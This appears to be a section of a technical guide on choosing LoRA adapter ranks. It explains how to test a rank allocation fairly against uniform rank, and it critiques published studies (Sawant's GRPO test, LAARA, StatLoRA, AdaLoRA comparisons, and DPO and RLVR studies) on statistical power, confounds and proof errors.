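Memory is rarely a reason to avoid a high starting rank. Training with Adam takes about 16 bytes per trainable parameter, by the GoRA paper's count, so all-linear adapters on Llama-3.1-8B need about 0.67 GB at rank 16 and 0.17 GB at rank 4, while the frozen model takes 16 GB in bf16. Calculating the ranks can take more memory than training the adapters. GoRA's full set of gradients would take another 14 GB in bf16 unless the software moves it off the GPU, so RSRA or SR-LoRA is a better choice when memory is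 tight.

If the best rank is unknown and there is time for only one training run, the simplest option is to train ordinary LoRA at a generous rank and then truncate it. Truncating to several sizes takes minutes, and the user can compare them on validation data. Methods that prune during training need a final budget or penalty strength in advance, and a poor choice can mean another run. SR-LoRA suits training adapters for many tasks on one model, because a single calculation sets the ranks for all of them.

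When several runs are available, tuning the learning rate first makes sense. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that the learning rate affected results more than any other setting, and that well-tuned LoRA matched or beat most of its variants.

A smaller rank saves nothing at deployment if the adapter will be merged into the base model, but it helps when a server keeps many separate adapters and loads them on demand. DyLoRA suits a server that has to change rank while running, because lowering the rank only requires reading fewer rows and columns and adjusting the scale. Truncation suits a fixed set of ranks and also works on adapters that are already trained.

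## How to check a rank allocation against uniform rank

Every method for setting ranks produces a rank map, which assigns a rank to each matrix. To test whether a map is worth using, one can train ordinary LoRA once with those ranks and once with uniform rank, then compare the results. In published comparisons, the setups often differ in more than their ranks, and some comparisons are too small to detect the effects they report.

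### A fair test

| Requirement | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Give both adapters the same number of parameters | Mistaking a larger adapter for a better map |
| Tune the learning rate separately for each | Penalizing the adapter that needs a different rate |
| Keep α/r the same in every matrix | Mistaking a stronger update for extra capacity |
| Repeat each run with several seeds | Mistaking a lucky run for a real gain |
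| Report results on tasks that played no part in choosing the map, rate or checkpoint | Fitting the choices to the test |
| Retrain with the same ranks shuffled among layers | Crediting the map with an effect that any uneven map would have |

Shuffling the ranks among matrices of the same module type keeps the parameter count the same, because those matrices have the same shape in every layer. Several shuffles are better than one, since a single shuffle may resemble the original allocation. If the allocation outperforms its shuffled versions, the placement of the rank matters, and if it also outperforms uniform rank, it is worth using. An allocation that only matches its shuffled versions contains no useful information about layers, even if it scores well.

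Keeping α/r constant stops a cut in rank from strengthening the remaining terms, but it also gives a matrix with more terms a larger total update. If the result is close, the comparison is worth repeating with α constant instead.

With three seeds per allocation, you can detect only fairly large gains. If scores have a standard deviation of one point across seeds, the two means must differ by about 2.3 points for a t-test to reach the usual 5% significance level.

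If a method changes ranks during training, as AdaLoRA does, its final rank allocation should also be tested in a fresh run of ordinary LoRA. If the gain over uniform rank disappears, it came from the training procedure and not from the allocation.

A first check that takes little compute is to train with uniform rank at half and double the planned value. If the score barely changes, capacity is not limiting the model, and redistributing rank is unlikely to help much. In their study of LoRA variants, He and colleagues raised the rank from 8 to 128 on Llama-3.1-8B. The best score on GSM8K, a grade-school math test, rose only from 75.5% to 76.6%.

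### A test with GRPO

In *When Gradient Importance Lies*, Sawant (2026) ran part of this test for RL. Sawant trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K for 1,000 steps of GRPO, with rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. Every run used adapters on all seven matrices in each of the 28 layers, with α/r fixed at 2 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

Sawant first did a run with uniform rank 32, recorded the gradient norms of each layer's adapters, and then divided the same total rank, 28 × 32 = 896, in proportion to those norms. Layer 15 had the largest share of the gradient, 4.68%, so its rank was 0.0468 × 896 ≈ 42, rounded to 40. Layer 26 had the smallest, 2.15%, and got rank 20. The test used 200 held-out problems.

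| Ranks | Adapter parameters | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 0 | 66.0% | 132 |
| Uniform, 32 | 36.9M | 74.5% | 149 |
| Proportional to gradient, 20–40 | 36.9M | 70.0% | 140 |
| Random, 16–48 | 36.9M | 67.5% | 135 |
| Proportional, smaller budget, 12–31 | 25.8M | 65.0% | 130 |

Sawant's random ranks range from 16 to 48 and the proportional ranks from 20 to 40, so the random ranks can't be a shuffle of the proportional ones, though Sawant describes them that way. The random allocation was more uneven and also placed the ranks differently, and either difference could explain its lower score.

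Sawant argues that reallocating rank didn't help because the gradient was spread too evenly across layers. The largest layer share was only 2.17 times the smallest, so in Sawant's view, taking rank from any layer removed capacity it needed. Sawant contrasts this with SFT, citing Shi and colleagues for a much more concentrated pattern. But Shi and colleagues ranked single matrices by learned scores, not layers by gradient norm, and Sawant ran no SFT for comparison. It is therefore unknown whether GRPO has a flatter gradient profile than SFT on this model.

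### How strong is the result?

The gap between uniform and proportional ranks is 4.5 points, or nine problems. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the gap is

√[(0.745 × 0.255 + 0.700 × 0.300) / 200] ≈ 4.5 points

so the gap is about one standard error. A difference at least this large would appear by chance in roughly three out of ten such tests. Even the 8.5-point gain from training with uniform rank is less than two standard errors.

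The number of problems n needed for each model to detect a true gap between accuracies p₁ and p₂, with 80% power at the 5% level, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 74.5% and 70.0%, this gives about 1,550 problems. The GSM8K test set has only 1,319, which would give about 73% power.

Both models answered the same problems, so a paired test could be more sensitive. It counts only the problems that one model solved and the other missed. With a net difference of nine, an exact paired test would reach the 5% level only if the models disagreed on 17 or fewer of the 200 problems. Sawant doesn't report the number of disagreements.

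More test problems would make it clearer whether these two trained models differ, but not whether one rank map works better than the other. With one seed for each map, the gap could come from the order of the training examples or the randomly sampled answers.

All four adapters also finished training with similar correctness rewards, 0.74–0.77, which gives little reason to believe in a large effect. Noise in the small test set is a simpler explanation for the results than Sawant's conclusion that uneven ranks harmed generalization. Reducing some layers from rank 32 to 20 is also unlikely to have done much harm, given that Thinking Machines matched full fine-tuning with rank-1 adapters in a similar RL task on a larger model.

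Sawant rightly calls the result preliminary. It doesn't support gradient-proportional ranks under GRPO, but it doesn't establish that they are worse than uniform rank either. The 2.5-point gap between proportional and random ranks is even weaker evidence, so it can't confirm Sawant's claim that the gradient identified the layers that matter.

### When rank changes the importance score

Sawant also recorded gradients during the runs with uneven ranks. With proportional ranks, the ratio between the largest and smallest layer's share of the gradient grew from 2.17 to 3.00. With random ranks, the correlation between a layer's rank and its gradient share was 0.97. Sawant concludes that a layer with more rank receives more gradient, which makes it look more important, so a method that measures importance again would give it still more rank.

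Much of this follows from the formula for B's gradient, (α/r)GAᵀ. A has r rows of similar length, so with α/r constant, the gradient's norm grows roughly as √r even if nothing else about the layer changes. The table applies this rule to the four layers for which Sawant gives figures. It leaves out a small correction that would make the shares add up to 100%.

| Layer | Share at rank 32 | New rank | Share expected from √r | Measured share |
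|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4.53% | 40 | 5.06% | 5.12% |
| 24 | 2.23% | 20 | 1.76% | 1.71% |
| 1 | 3.09% | 48 | 3.78% | 4.21% |
| 10 | 3.93% | 16 | 2.78% | 2.85% |

The rule comes close in three of the four cases. It also predicts a ratio of 2.17 × √(40/20) ≈ 3.07 for the proportional run, compared with the measured 3.00. Sawant argues that parameter counts can't be the whole explanation because the effect also appears within one module type, where all the matrices have the same shape. But the adapters on those matrices still have different ranks, so the √r effect remains.

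The rule probably doesn't fully explain the correlation. In the random run, the layers' original shares varied more than √r did, which should have kept the correlation well below 0.97. A stronger feedback may exist, but four layers from single runs are too few to tell.

If layer importance is measured again after the ranks have changed, the layers with the most rank will tend to look the most important. The results can therefore seem to confirm even a random allocation, and a method that updates ranks repeatedly could keep adding rank to the same layers. Measuring importance once, with every matrix at the same rank, avoids this problem.

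With α/r constant, dividing each adapter's gradient norm by √r removes most of this bias. If α is constant instead, the norm falls roughly as 1/√r, so the bias favors lower-rank adapters. GoRA avoids the bias by using the gradients of the frozen pretrained matrices, which don't depend on the adapter's rank when B starts at zero. Kumaravelu and colleagues avoid it by training every adapter at the same rank and reducing the ranks only afterward.

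### The argument that uniform rank is suboptimal

Tripathi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LAARA*, argue that uniform rank can't be optimal. Their argument uses the Fisher information matrix of a layer, F = E[ggᵀ], where g is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct answer. F describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in that layer. Its effective rank is

erank(F) = exp(−Σ λ̄_i log λ̄_i)

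where the λ̄_i are the eigenvalues of F divided by their sum. If n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is n. If one eigenvalue dominates, it is close to 1.

They define a layer's optimal rank as the smallest one that brings the loss within a tolerance ε of the best full-rank change to that layer, with all other layers held fixed. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Every eigenvalue of F is positive in every layer.
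- At least two layers have different effective ranks.

The proof first argues that a layer's optimal rank is at least a constant times its effective rank, then concludes that optimal ranks differ between layers. Any single rank must therefore be too low for some layer or higher than another needs.

The proof's last step is sound, but the step before it is not. Different lower bounds don't imply different values, since a number that must be at least 3 and one that must be at least 5 can both be 6. The proof avoids this problem by treating the lower bound as an upper bound.

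The proof also assumes that the loss has zero gradient before fine-tuning. If the curvature is positive in every direction too, the pretrained weights are already at a minimum, and the best change to every layer is zero. The assumption of positive curvature fails if F describes the adapter parameters, as in the paper's definition. Doubling B and halving A leaves BA the same, so the predictions don't change in that direction and F has a zero eigenvalue.

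It is still plausible that layers need different ranks. But even a correct version of the theorem would be little help in choosing between maps. Under the theorem, uniform rank is suboptimal if one layer has more rank than it needs, but the excess may waste parameters without hurting the model. The theorem also covers only one layer at a time, whereas in real training other layers can make up for a layer with too little rank.

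According to a second theorem, the optimal rank never decreases toward the output, because gradients shrink as they pass back through the network. In the paper's own measurements of DeBERTaV3-base, however, the effective rank of the weight changes fell from about 6 in the first layer to about 2 in the last, even though the later layers had larger gradients.

LAARA gives more rank to layers with larger squared adapter gradients, which it remeasures during training. It changes a layer's rank only when two consecutive measurements give the same new value. On RTE, a small sentence-inference task, LAARA scored 87.7% and LoRA 85.2%, averaged over three seeds with tuned learning rates. On GSM8K with Llama-3.2-3B, LAARA scored 27.2% and LoRA 24.5%, a gap of about 1.6 standard errors, and LAARA used 17% fewer parameters.

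These gains may not come from the rank map. In the RTE experiment, α stayed at 16 while the ranks ranged from 2 to 8, so a rank-2 adapter had four times the multiplier of the rank-8 LoRA baseline. Tripathi and colleagues did not test a shuffled version of their map.

### A statistical test for each term

*Statistical Inference for Rank Allocation in Low-Rank Adaptation* offers a more careful way to decide which rank-one terms to remove. Its method, StatLoRA, scores each term repeatedly during training and assumes that the term's true score is at least a threshold Δ unless the evidence suggests otherwise. After t steps, it computes

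T = √t · (mean score − Δ) / σ̂ and p = Φ(T)

where σ̂ estimates the noise in the scores, allowing for the fact that neighboring steps are related, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It removes the terms with the smallest p-values first, until the adapter fits the rank budget.

Suppose Δ = 1 and two terms have a mean score of 0.8 after 100 steps. The first has σ̂ = 1, so T = −2 and p = 0.02. The second has σ̂ = 2, so T = −1 and p = 0.16. The method removes the first term sooner because its low score is more certain.

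The paper supports the normal approximation by proving a central limit theorem for Adam and two related optimizers. The theorem describes training that settles toward a fixed point, so it may fit poorly when pruning happens early. The rank budget determines how many terms the method removes, so a tight budget can make it remove terms even when the evidence for removing them is weak.

The paper reports results comparable to or better than LoRA and AdaLoRA at matched rank budgets, on models including Qwen2.5-7B. But the p-values only concern whether a term's score in one run is below Δ. Showing that the resulting rank allocation beats uniform rank still requires separate training runs.

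### Tuned LoRA against AdaLoRA

He et al. tested LoRA and about 19 variants at rank 8 over a wide range of learning rates. They included AdaLoRA to represent the methods that move rank between matrices.

| Test | LoRA at 10⁻⁴ | AdaLoRA at 10⁻⁴ | LoRA, best rate | AdaLoRA, best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.2 | 61.5 | 75.5 | 71.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 45.3 | 39.3 | 48.2 | 45.7 |
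| GLUE average | 79.7 | 72.5 | 79.7 | 79.8 |
| Image classification average | 88.9 | 79.7 | 90.8 | 90.5 |

At a shared learning rate of 10⁻⁴, AdaLoRA does much worse than LoRA on every test. When each method uses its best rate, the gap almost disappears on GLUE and image classification, but LoRA still leads in mathematics and programming. AdaLoRA's best GSM8K score came at 10⁻³, the highest rate tested, so a higher rate might have narrowed the gap on that test.

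The GLUE result also depends on whether each task gets its own learning rate. The average includes WNLI, a tiny task on which almost no run did better than always giving the same answer. Without WNLI, AdaLoRA leads LoRA by 84.6 to 83.6 at the rates in the table. When the best rate is chosen for each of the other eight tasks, LoRA leads by 85.1 to 84.7. Neither lead is reliable, because the scores come from one seed and use the best test result from ten epochs.

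In the study's timing test on Llama-3.1-8B, AdaLoRA took 12 hours and 10 minutes to train, and LoRA took 4 hours and 42 minutes. With this implementation, you could train LoRA twice in the time AdaLoRA takes to train once, and use the second run to test another learning rate or seed.

### Tests with DPO and larger RL runs

No published study appears to have tested an adaptive rank allocator under DPO. The closest is *Hierarchical Alignment* (Chen, Dong and Zhang, 2025), which tested fixed rank maps. It trained attention adapters on 10,000 preference pairs and compared rank 16 in the middle third of the layers with rank 5 or 6 in every layer. The parameter counts matched exactly, α/r was always 2, and each setting was run with three seeds.

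Concentrating the rank in the middle layers lowered the loss on held-out preference pairs by 0.0086 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.0057 for Llama-3.1-8B, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. Chen and colleagues also moved the block of adapted layers up and down the network, which serves much the same purpose as shuffling. For Qwen, the mean loss ranged from 0.692 with the block at the bottom of the network to 0.675 at the best position, near the middle.

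The DPO loss starts at log 2 ≈ 0.693 because the model and its reference copy are identical before training, and all these losses are close to that value. Every run used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which was probably too low for these adapters to learn much. The comparison may therefore show which layers learn fastest at first rather than which map is best after full training.

The lower loss didn't reliably produce better answers either. For Qwen, one of three AI judges preferred the answers from the middle-layer adapter and the other two found no clear difference. For Llama, both judges that compared answers in pairs preferred the adapter spread over all layers.

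For RL, *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger comparison than Sawant's. Yin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 17,400 math problems, with rank-32 adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices. AdaLoRA averaged 44.2% on six math benchmarks, and LoRA 42.5%. They report that the group of methods that includes AdaLoRA kept its advantage at 7B.

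The size of AdaLoRA's advantage is uncertain. It scored 3.8 points lower than LoRA on AIME 2024 and 3.8 points higher on AIME 2025, two competition tests of 30 problems each. The published averages also don't match the six listed accuracies, whose plain means are 38.1% for AdaLoRA, 36.6% for LoRA and 36.6% for the model before training. By that calculation, training with LoRA didn't raise the average, which suggests that the shared learning rate of 10⁻⁵ didn't suit it.

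The comparison also can't separate the effect of AdaLoRA's rank map from that of its three-factor form, because it doesn't include the three-factor form with uniform rank. No RL study appears to have tested a rank map with separately tuned learning rates, several seeds and a true shuffle of the same ranks.
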